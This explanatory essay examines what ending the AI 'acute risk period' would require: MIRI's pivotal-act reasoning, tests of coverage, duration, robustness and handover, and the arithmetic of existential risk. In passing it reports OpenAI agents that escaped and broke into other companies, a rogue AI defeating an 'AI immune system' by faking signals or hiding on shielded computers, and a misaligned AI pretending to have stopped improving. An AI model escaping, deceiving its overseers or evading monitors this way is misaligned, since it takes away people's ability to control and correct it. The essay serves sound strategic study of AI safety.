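# What ending the acute risk period from AI would actually require

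## The acute risk period and the plan to end it

In AI safety, the acute risk period is the time when some developer could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the idea central to its strategic thinking in December 2017. Proposals for ending the period now range from pauses of a few months to permanent global monitoring, and they differ widely on what would be enough.

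Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly every kind of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the problem of making such systems pursue the goals their developers intend, which current training methods do not guarantee. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

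The worry behind these terms is that a misaligned AI, once more capable than the people in charge of it, could take control and keep it. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Why one careful developer is not enough

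Suppose that one company declines to build AGI, or builds one and keeps it harmless. Other companies still have their chips and can still read the published research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Whatever the exact figures, weaker and weaker actors gain the ability to destroy the world as better algorithms reduce the computing power required and chips keep spreading.

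In the discussion under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, his colleague Rob Bensinger argued that if nothing intervenes, an ordinary consumer will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a mass-market personal computer. Another participant agreed but stressed that dangerous AI would first come within reach of major states, then of smaller states and large companies, and only later of small groups and individuals. That order matters for any plan, because the number of actors to stop may be small for some years.

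A careful developer also runs short of time. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, an essay on leaving safety research until AGI is close, argues that if researchers at that stage do not deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will. Hiring ten times as many people does not make conceptual research go ten times faster. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017), Yudkowsky expected even a good project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet safely use for anything decisive, but that anyone could use to cause a catastrophe by removing the safeguards and running it at full power. He thought that a leak of the code during that year would be fatal, and that a leak of only the key ideas might let a rival build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

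Even a complete technical solution would not be enough, since other developers would still have to adopt it. *Alignment is not all you need* treats this as a separate coordination problem, in which developers in several countries build frontier AI, those who don't cooperate stand to gain a lot, and the means of enforcement are weak. So the careful developer, or someone else, has to change what the other developers can do. MIRI's writers call such an action a pivotal act, meaning one that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by stopping others from building a catastrophic AI.

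### MIRI's chain of reasoning

In the closing part of its annual fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) set out its view of how this might happen. It worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking what would most likely bring that about, then asking the same about each answer until it reached something a person could do immediately.

The chain of reasoning starts from the goal of good long-run outcomes for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that people know very little about what such outcomes look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of them would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable, unhurried period in which decision-makers can improve their judgement and researchers can solve "the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems".

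A stable period in turn requires an end to the acute risk period. As long as there is a significant chance that AGI will cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under such pressure to go very badly. The plan is therefore to deal with the immediate danger first and only then take up the long-run questions. Soares later used the same ordering to answer the objection that no small group should get to decide humanity's future. He agreed, and replied that whoever ends the acute risk period should do so before making any lasting decision, then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. To illustrate the need for that room, he asked readers to imagine the Romans locking in their morals two thousand years ago.

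The earlier steps in the chain have little to do with any particular technology, but the next is the claim that ending the period will take a risk-mitigating technology. MIRI wrote that several plausible future technologies could do this but didn't name them. A reader later guessed that they included whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and the enhancement of human intelligence. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any of them, and concluded that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI develop it. The AGI would be task-directed, meaning its operators would give it a fairly small set of concrete problems in science and engineering and would not let it act freely in the world. MIRI called this system a minimal aligned AGI, which is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.

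The remaining links concern the project that would build it. This project would need a long enough lead over its rivals to allow time for safety work, along with tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. Its developers would have to understand what each part of the system was working on and how the parts fitted together. Leading researchers would therefore have to choose easily understood designs from the start, because MIRI did not expect that most kinds of AGI could be aligned later without many years of delay. MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

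Some readers took the list for MIRI's own work plan. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* (2018), Bensinger explained that MIRI was not trying to build AGI, and that the list described what its staff would be least surprised to see happen, assuming things turn out well. This makes the chain a weaker claim than it first appears, since the most likely route to a good outcome can still be very unlikely. MIRI also granted in a footnote that other paths existed and deserved some of the world's resources. The step from "the period must end" to "a new technology must end it" was thus a forecast about which route would become available first, and it could become outdated.

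### What "minimal" refers to

Bensinger also corrected a misreading of the word "minimal". At least two people had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", as though MIRI were advising developers to do as little safety work as they could get away with and then deploy. MIRI's advice was to make alignment the top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it as few capabilities as the task allows. Each additional capability has to be aligned and gives the system another way to go wrong. For example, a system built to solve problems in materials engineering doesn't need to be good at persuading its operators.

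However, Bensinger wanted a system that would fail safely even if it turned out much smarter than its designers intended, rather than one that was safe only because it was weak. One commenter asked about a project that kept its system below the level of intelligence at which it expected an unsolved alignment problem to cause trouble. Bensinger answered that a team relying heavily on this approach for its first AGI was probably in a really bad state. He preferred a system that doesn't look for harmful solutions to one that looks for them but lacks the hardware to find them.

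Another commenter doubted that a minimal AGI could exist. He argued that there is no minimal arithmetician, because a person either understands arithmetic and can build a perfect calculator or doesn't and will build a useless one. If intelligence has a similarly simple core, the first AGI will already have the highest level of capability. AI has not developed that way so far, and systems exist at many intermediate levels. But MIRI's plan needs a system strong enough to end the acute risk period and still weak enough to align, and nobody can say whether such a level of capability exists without first saying what ending the period takes.

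### The missing test

MIRI's 2017 text has no test for when the acute risk period has ended. The closest is its statement that AGI carries a significant chance of existential catastrophe over the next few decades, which suggests that the period ends once that chance is no longer significant. MIRI did not specify how small the chance must be, who would measure it, or whether it must stay small after those decades.

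The omission would matter if, for example, some event set every AI project in the world back by ten years. Nobody could then destroy the world with AGI tomorrow, which is the condition Soares has in mind when he describes humanity taking its time. But the chance of catastrophe over the next few decades might hardly change, and by MIRI's wording the acute risk period would not have ended.

This reflects two different ideas of what it means to end the period. In the first, the act removes the danger permanently. AI can no longer cause an existential catastrophe, or the chance is so low and so stable that nobody needs to plan around it. Writers on existential risk call a similar condition existential security. In the second, the act gains time. Dangerous AI remains possible, but something holds it back while people work to remove the danger.

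MIRI's text fits the time-gaining idea better in one important respect. It lists the full alignment of autonomous AGI among the tasks for the stable period. So when that period begins, nobody yet knows how to align such a system, and something must keep stopping people from building one and causing the catastrophe. In the document he wrote a month earlier, Yudkowsky said he did not think the first task-directed AGI could defend the world against a true superintelligence, and he expected its operators to need a continuing major effort just to run it safely. He concluded that a central authority would have to keep monitoring every other project, with the power to veto anything potentially world-destroying. The acute risk period would then stay ended only as long as that authority kept doing this. The same authority could also block good uses of AI, and Yudkowsky warned that a bad one might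 deprive humanity of its long-run future.

The benefits that MIRI and Soares expect from the stable period, however, require more than a temporary setback. Soares describes people doing as much science and analysis as they need before they commit to anything, which is possible only if they face no deadline. A ten-year setback would give them one, and by the eighth or ninth year the haste that the plan was meant to remove would return. No one knows how long the work would take. Soares refers to the "long reflection", the philosopher Toby Ord's term for an extended period of thought about humanity's future, but adds that a short one would be better if it sufficed, and that it might take little calendar time if aligned AIs or uploaded humans did much of the thinking.

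The word "solve" in "solving alignment" is similarly ambiguous. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes avoiding loss of control in the relatively near term from avoiding it perpetually, and notes that his definition of a solution guarantees neither. It also doesn't guarantee that a careful developer can keep up with extremely incautious ones. A laboratory could therefore solve alignment in his sense without bringing the acute risk period any closer to an end.

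The 2017 chain is easier to defend when read as a plan to gain time, but a fixed delay would not be enough. The protection has to last until the work is done, and since nobody knows how long that will take, it has to be extendable.

### MIRI's turn to international agreements

MIRI no longer puts its main hope in this plan. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and in 2023 the organisation changed course. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had long had much more hope in a solution built on aligned AI, because they thought such an agreement would obviously be difficult to enforce. They changed their minds because they lost confidence that anyone would find the technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers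 took the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected.

Commenters on Soares's 2022 essay were already disputing whether governments can act fast enough. Bensinger thought that most hopes for governance needed something like fifty years of experience with human-level AI, and that the world might get one to five. The participant who had stressed the order of proliferation replied with examples from arms control. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. These examples fairly illustrate how quickly governments can negotiate once they want an agreement. But the same participant said that strategists had largely worked out the ideas behind the 1972 nuclear agreements by about 1960, so it took about twelve years to get from the ideas to the agreements.

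MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem, and in 2025 its governance team drafted an international agreement to bring this about. Under the 2024 update, the restrictions may end only once humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, have changed drastically and people can keep the systems out of malicious or incautious hands. The new strategy still lacks a test for this, and MIRI concedes in a footnote that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to go ahead. To get around this problem, Soares suggested pursuing brain emulation or the enhancement of human cognition instead, where he thought the risks were far lower and success would be much easier to recognise.

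AI has advanced a long way since 2017. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state, and OpenAI agents that escaped and broke into other companies. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica, 2026). *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) estimates that if nobody slows development, the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028.

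## Four tests of whether an act is enough

MIRI's 2017 plan had no test for when the acute risk period is over, but Yudkowsky had already set a standard for the act that was meant to end it. He published the standard in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he was writing background reading for alignment researchers.

### What counts as a pivotal act

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, alignment researchers used "pivotal" mainly for events that secure a win for humanity or make one far more likely.

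Yudkowsky expected readers to be tempted to stretch the term and asked them not to. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety. Someone who would rather study how self-driving lorries cause unemployment can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step is true, the study would hardly change humanity's prospects, because lorry drivers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on how countries treat each other.

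Yudkowsky used a deck of cards to illustrate which acts are pivotal. Most of the cards are AI systems of no lasting importance. The aces are superintelligences, and red aces turn out well while black aces turn out badly. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently blocks every ace would matter enormously, though he noted that it isn't necessarily good, since it blocks the red aces too. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal even though the dealing continues. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, nor is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although he called the small increase highly desirable.

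His examples of possible pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are far smarter than anyone alive now, and having a limited AI upload human researchers and run them at high speed. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't qualify.

Yudkowsky counted preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act, and added that in the nice case the AI would do this "only temporarily". He didn't say how long. He seems to have seen the time limit as an advantage, presumably because a permanent block could itself be bad. Yet he rated a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, alongside a gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. Duration therefore can't be the only criterion,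 since a temporary block can qualify while a regime that might last for centuries may not. Arbital gives no reason for the borderline rating. One explanation that fits both entries is that monitoring delays the danger without changing the conditions that produce it.

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Someone replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. If that plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years are enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as necessary. Raemon agreed, and said that people who proposed delays had seemed surprised in conversation to learn that they also needed a plan for the time gained.

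### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains the best-known argument that a pivotal act takes a powerful AI. Points 4 to 7 of its long numbered list make up the core of it:

1. The world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and progress in software both come to a complete halt across the whole Earth.
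2. Building a weak system that is safe because it is weak doesn't help. A sponge is safe too, but it won't prevent Facebook AI Research (Meta's laboratory) from destroying the world six months later.
3. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, somebody must align an AI well enough to perform one very large task that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the world's graphics chips, which he called a mild overestimate of the power required.
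4. No weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to be easy enough for an AI that is safe through sheer lack of ability, strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and still beyond what people can do today without AI.

The exception in the first step matters because if governments did halt both kinds of progress everywhere, nobody would need an AI to perform the act, and the rest of the argument would not apply. The first step is therefore a forecast about politics, and MIRI now works for roughly the outcome that Yudkowsky ruled out. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Of the four who commented on this step, three were unsure and one mostly disagreed. One of the unsure respondents thought that cooperation among Western laboratories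 was feasible and might end the acute risk period.

The time spans in the argument describe when a rival arrives, not how long the protection has to last. Yudkowsky gives two years as the gap between the leader and five followers, and elsewhere the next developer destroys the world after six months, a year or three years. On a literal reading, an act that held for thirteen months would satisfy the fourth step, even if the world ended the month after. But in the same paragraph Yudkowsky describes the task as preventing any other AGI from coming into existence, with no time limit, which is a much stricter requirement.

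### Coverage, duration, robustness and handover

It helps to divide "enough" into four tests, each with a lenient and a strict version.

| Test | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: whom does the act stop? | The few developers closest to a dangerous AI | Everyone who could build or misuse one, including secret state projects and small groups |
| Duration: for how long? | Until the next rival would have arrived, somewhere between six months and three years | Until the work of the stable period is finished, however long that takes |
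| Robustness: against what countermeasures? | Careless or half-hearted violations | Determined cheating, theft, rebuilding, retaliation, and attacks by AIs on the enforcers |
| Handover: what does the time gained lead to? | Somebody has a plausible plan for using it | The danger is gone, or a stated exit condition tells people when they may lift the restrictions |

Coverage matters because stopping one developer doesn't stop the others. Even if an act stopped Facebook AI Research in particular, Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin*, an eager open-source project might still destroy the world a year later. Theft can also add developers after an act has succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, calls for strong security around AI models and algorithms because stolen ones would let more actors compete at the frontier.

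In its strictest form, coverage requires an act to cover even people whose AIs are aligned. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where many people own AGIs that faithfully do what their owners intend, and nobody has carried out a pivotal act. The number of AGIs able to improve themselves keeps growing, and eventually somebody tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. An act that stops only misaligned AIs would not prevent this.

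The "AI immune system" that the AI researcher Andrew Critch sketched in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) illustrates the test of robustness. In his sketch, the whole internet becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch offered it only as an illustration and asked readers to set aside whether it would be enough, but commenters raised objections. One pointed out that a rogue AI could stop the alarm from sounding, fake the signal that an emitter had fired, or move to shielded computers. Another asked what would happen if the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia and had to fire into another country. The network might work well against a clumsy AI that didn't try to hide, but still fail against a clever one or start a war.

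Raemon's readers had neglected the handover test, which sets the length of time an act has to cover. One commenter's preferred pivotal act was to delay AGI by ten years and use that time to solve alignment. He expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough for OpenAI to solve in the six months by which he thought it led. His proposal passes the lenient test because it is a plan. It passes the strict test if ten years are enough, but the commenter who had raised the six-year example distrusted all such figures. In his view, the assumption that researchers will achieve something very novel within a given number of years often turns out to be false.

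### Why stricter tests take more capable AI

Making any of these tests stricter can only remove acts from the list of those that pass. Let S(T) be the set of acts that pass a test T. For each act a, let c(a) be the capability of the weakest AI that could carry it out, with c(a) = 0 if people can do it without AI. The least capability that is enough for the test is then

m(T) = the smallest c(a) among the acts in S(T).

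If T′ is a stricter version of T, every act that passes T′ also passes T, so S(T′) is a subset of S(T) and m(T′) ≥ m(T). Similarly, the cheapest hotel with a swimming pool can't cost less than the cheapest hotel. They cost the same if the cheapest hotel has a pool, and there may be no hotel with a pool. If no act passes the stricter test, no level of AI capability is enough. The argument simplifies by putting capability on a single scale, when a real AI might be brilliant at hacking and poor at persuasion.

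Suppose, using invented figures, that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms halve the number every year. All governments agree to inspect every data centre with more than 20,000 chips and to shut down any dangerous training they find. After two years a rival still needs 25,000 chips, so the inspectors catch it, and the agreement passes the test "no rival for two years". About four months later, the requirement drops below 20,000 chips, and a rival can train its system in a data centre too small to be inspected. If solving alignment takes ten years, the agreement fails the test "no rival until alignment is solved" by more than seven years.

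Inspecting large data centres takes no AI, since buildings of that size are hard to hide. But if algorithms keep improving, a rival that needs 100,000 chips at the start will need only about 100 by the tenth year. Finding every cluster that small would require more surveillance than any government has achieved, and perhaps a powerful AI to run it. The governments could instead stop research on algorithms, which would keep the requirement at 100,000 chips and let the same inspections work for the full decade. This is why Yudkowsky's exception in the first step requires a halt to progress in software as well as hardware. The governments would then have to police what researchers discover and share, which is much harder to detect than a building.

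The agreement is the same under both tests. If researchers already had a method that would solve alignment in two years, the agreement would be enough.

### Is there a weak pivotal act?

A comment on alignment researcher Jan Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) restates Yudkowsky's fourth step as a claim about two thresholds. As AIs improve, at some point X they become able to kill everyone if nobody controls them. At some point Y, people working with their AIs become able to carry out a pivotal act. In these terms, Yudkowsky claims that X comes before Y. If Y comes first, a weak pivotal act exists.

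The strictness of the test affects only Y. If a pivotal act must prevent every other AGI from ever existing, Y is so far off that the claim is close to true by definition. The comments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* support this. One respondent agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts if such an act must prevent any other AGI, and a second agreed if it must be discrete, powerful and "gameboard-flipping". A third agreed with caveats about cooperation. The one who disagreed thought there might be technical solutions without highly general, independent AI, or without deploying AI at all.

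The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Yudkowsky excluded anything that people can already do for themselves, so the data centre agreement in the example would not refute him even if it worked perfectly. This leaves out an important middle category of acts, which people could carry out if they agreed to but can't agree on. A weak AI might help with these, and some of the DeepMind respondents wanted to use AI to help people cooperate, explain the risks of misalignment or design better regulation. Yudkowsky answered that having a language model make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would not stop Facebook AI Research. He is surely right about that, but the example is feeble and doesn't settle what AI could do for inspectors or negotiators.

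Whether useful abilities will arrive before dangerous ones is still an empirical question. Yudkowsky expected them to arrive together, because most interesting tasks take general cognitive ability, and a system that has learned to solve the problems its developers care about can usually solve others too. He also argued that nobody had named a weak pivotal act and that there was no reason to expect one. The failed search is some evidence for his view, but it was conducted by a small community that mostly looked for single dramatic acts.

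Kulveit argues that if AI improves continuously, there will be intermediate systems, perhaps slightly superhuman in some fields but still bad at planning to kill everyone. Developers could learn from their mistakes with these systems and use them to help align the next ones. Events have supported the prediction that such systems would exist. The Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state and the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies are dangerous and highly capable, and humanity has survived them. But nobody has used them to end the acute risk period. Their existence also doesn't establish which threshold comes first, since X and Y could both still lie ahead, in the order Yudkowsky feared.

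The time spent in between matters too. One of Kulveit's commenters saw no practical difference between a sudden jump and a continuous rise from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. He expected people to waste even two years, but thought thirty would be very different. The reply was that a developer with good oversight could notice the rise and stop, to which another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving. The dispute has continued since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* criticizes the book for skipping from current models to strong superintelligence, past the period when large amounts of AI labour might help with alignment.

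Better defences might also push X further away. One participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay wanted a future in which no single AI could ever kill everyone. The commenter who had described the two thresholds wanted this too but doubted that it was realistic. People would have to finish their defences against plagues, attacks on the power grid, the hijacking of military hardware and much else before an out-of-control AI could exploit any of these weaknesses. They would have to do so within the law and without fully trusting their own AIs. Armed forces, for instance, might refuse to give even an aligned AI access to the computers that control nuclear weapons. Byrnes (2022) similarly argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, and that the only feasible answers might be extreme,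 such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI.

These arguments make Yudkowsky's ordering plausible for the strict tests. They support it much less for an act that has to hold back a handful of known companies for two years, because the defenders would be dealing with companies and governments, and not yet with an uncontrolled AI.

### The dispute over the concept

Some critics object to the concept itself. Kulveit's essay lists "weak acts" and "pivotal acts" as one of several sharp distinctions that people adopt once they expect sudden jumps in AI. In their view, weak systems can't kill anyone and can't help, strong systems can help but will kill everyone by default, and nothing useful lies between them. Anyone who sorts actions the same way has to choose between one decisive act and many useless ones.

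A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* raised a similar objection, comparing AI safety to running a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe with many layers of defence that stop failures from spreading. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of a plant's safety doesn't come from interventions like that. He also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

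The defender replied that AGI is a new event with its own causes, so the shortage of precedents is little evidence about it. In this view, a general rule that heroic interventions seldom work doesn't help people recognize an exception, and those who rely on it too much will die. The defender also thought that vague plans feel hopeful mainly because their supporters never have to face the tradeoffs. This is a fair criticism of many plans, but it is a better argument for being specific about the result than for relying on a single act. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe outcome a plan was supposed to reach.

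The card game provides an argument against a strict reading of the definition. A card that adds one percentage point to the chance of a red ace isn't pivotal, but eighty such cards would raise the chance from 10% to 90%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise holds that no single act needs to be pivotal. Whether eighty such measures exist is an empirical question. They would also have to fill different gaps, since ten agreements with the same five companies wouldn't cover a sixth company.

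Critch accepted that there are no weak pivotal acts but drew the opposite lesson to Yudkowsky's. He had argued earlier, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, that planning such an act harms the institution that plans it. A laboratory that meant to destroy everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether they would one day turn on the company. Critch proposed that many states and companies bring about a pivotal outcome together, each building part of it, which he thought would be safer and more practical.

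Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused to take part. Dividing the work among many institutions doesn't answer those questions, because an immune system that leaves out one large country is just as incomplete if fifty governments built it as if one laboratory did. The DeepMind team took a position between the two men. Its members thought someone has to end the acute risk period, but they rejected the assumption that a few actors must do it in one discrete, unilateral step.

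## Existential security and the arithmetic of lasting risk

The strict versions of the duration and handover tests require protection until the danger is gone. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote about the long reflection, gave the most demanding account of what "gone" could mean. In *The Precipice* (2020), he called this goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It covers every existential risk, so a world that had dealt with AI but might still destroy itself with engineered pandemics would not have reached it.

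Reaching existential security takes two kinds of work, according to *Existential security*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The first is preserving humanity's potential by surviving the most pressing dangers of the next few decades. The second is protecting that potential permanently, with safeguards against dangers nobody has thought of yet. A pivotal act that stops a rival's AI belongs to the first kind. Ord thought people could work on both at once, whereas MIRI's plan leaves most of the second kind for the stable period.

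### What "stays low" has to mean

Ord asked for a small total risk over humanity's whole future, not zero risk, which he thought impossible and perhaps counterproductive to pursue. He compared this total to a budget that people can spend only once. Even a low risk in each century can add up to more than the budget allows. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

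The researcher Michael Aird pointed out that the risk doesn't have to keep falling. If some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, would end humanity in a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1%. Aird concluded that "stays low" must refer to the total risk across all time. The risk in a given century can rise a little, as long as the long-run trend is downward or the level is extremely low.

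This makes existential security hard to recognise. A secure world and a doomed one can face exactly the same danger this year and differ in how that danger changes later.

### Why a constant risk ends in catastrophe

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazard rates for successive years, meaning the chance of catastrophe in each year provided that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of surviving T years is

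S(T) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the probability of surviving T years is S(T) = (1 − h)^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, however small h is. At 1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium.

For lasting survival, the yearly hazards have to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The chance of surviving a year with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never greater than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving every year can't exceed e raised to minus the sum of all the hazards. That limit is zero if the sum grows without bound. The chance of surviving forever is greater than zero if the sum is finite and no single year brings certain doom.

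Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that. The risks add up to 20%, and multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives humanity about an 81% chance of surviving forever. Now suppose the risk is instead 10% divided by the number of the century, so 10% in the first, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on. The first two centuries are the same as before, and the risk still falls every century, but the sum of the risks grows without limit. Humanity's chance of survival drops below half after about 530 centuries and keeps falling toward zero.

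The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derived the same condition for a hazard rate that varies continuously. They concluded that if technology stopped advancing for good, the hazard rate would stay where it was and catastrophe would eventually be certain. They also imagined a shock that sends the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster. They argued that faster technological progress is usually safer in the long run, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage.

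Their argument applies to technology as a whole. They said that speeding up some technologies and delaying others is a different matter, so the result doesn't count against a halt confined to AI. The result also depends on where the danger comes from. They used "state risk" for the danger of living with a technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons, and "transition risk" for the danger of introducing a new one. If each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette, going faster only brings the rounds forward, and stopping avoids the remaining rounds. Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may easily be high.

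AI carries both transition risk and state risk. Running a superintelligence for the first time is a transition, but once the method is known, the world remains in a dangerous state for as long as somebody could repeat it badly.

### Dewey's version, with a risk for each project

Dewey (2015) applied this arithmetic to AI in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, two years before MIRI published its chain of reasoning. Fast takeoff is a rapid jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence. Dewey supposed that at some point each AI project will carry some existential risk from fast takeoff. If so, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until somebody ends the risk period.

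If each project has the same chance q of causing a catastrophe, humanity survives n projects with probability (1 − q)^n. Survival therefore depends on the number of projects as well as the risk of each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 2% and that the number of projects run each year doubles, starting with one in the first year. After six years there have been 63 projects, and the chance of survival is down to 28%. Halving the risk of each project to 1% would delay that drop by only one year, because the number of projects doubles annually.

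So while projects keep multiplying, safety work inside each one can end the period only if it reduces the risk per project faster than the number of projects grows. Dewey pointed out that many projects might be unable or unwilling to commit the resources for a robust solution to the control problem (keeping a powerful AI doing what people want), and that a strategy has to allow for this. He also thought that a strategy must withstand government involvement, since governments might nationalise, regulate or restrict projects.

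He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, meaning one that acts on its own judgement to remove the danger
- an AI-empowered project, in which people use a powerful AI to do so
- some other decisive technological advantage

MIRI's 2017 plan falls into the third class, and its current campaign for an international halt falls into the first. The fourth class would include a group that got far ahead by running human minds on computers. Two of Dewey's classes needn't use a powerful AI at all, so his list covers more options than Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* suggests.

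A year earlier, Dewey had been less willing to name solutions. His slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014) listed safety engineering, regulation and "radical solutions", including extreme surveillance, but he thought people probably knew too little to plan and carry out a complete solution. He recommended research that would leave later decision-makers better informed and coordinated, citing climate science as a model, and warned that this may take tens to hundreds of years. If Jurkovic's estimate of superintelligence by about 2028 is even roughly right, that approach is too slow on its own.

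### Thorstad's model

The same arithmetic can also weaken the usual case for reducing existential risk. In the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) used a model devised by Ord to argue that the higher the risk, the harder it is to show that reducing it has enormous value.

In the model, each century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand times if it is 0.1%.

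Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also makes humanity likely to perish in one of the next few centuries even if it survives this one. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. On these assumptions, removing all of this century's risk, from AI and everything else, would be worth one additional century.

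Thorstad tried several ways of raising the figure. *High risk, low reward*, a later version for *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, calculates the value of cutting the risk in every century at once. If the risk starts at 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. He also assumed that each century would be more valuable than the last. This raised the figure, but much less when the risk was high, because humanity would be unlikely to reach the more valuable later centuries.

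What does produce very large values is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Let this period last N centuries, and let V_safe be the value of the future that follows it. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe.

The first term can never exceed v, while the second can be very large, but only if N is small and the later risk is tiny. These are some of Thorstad's results, in centuries of human existence, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

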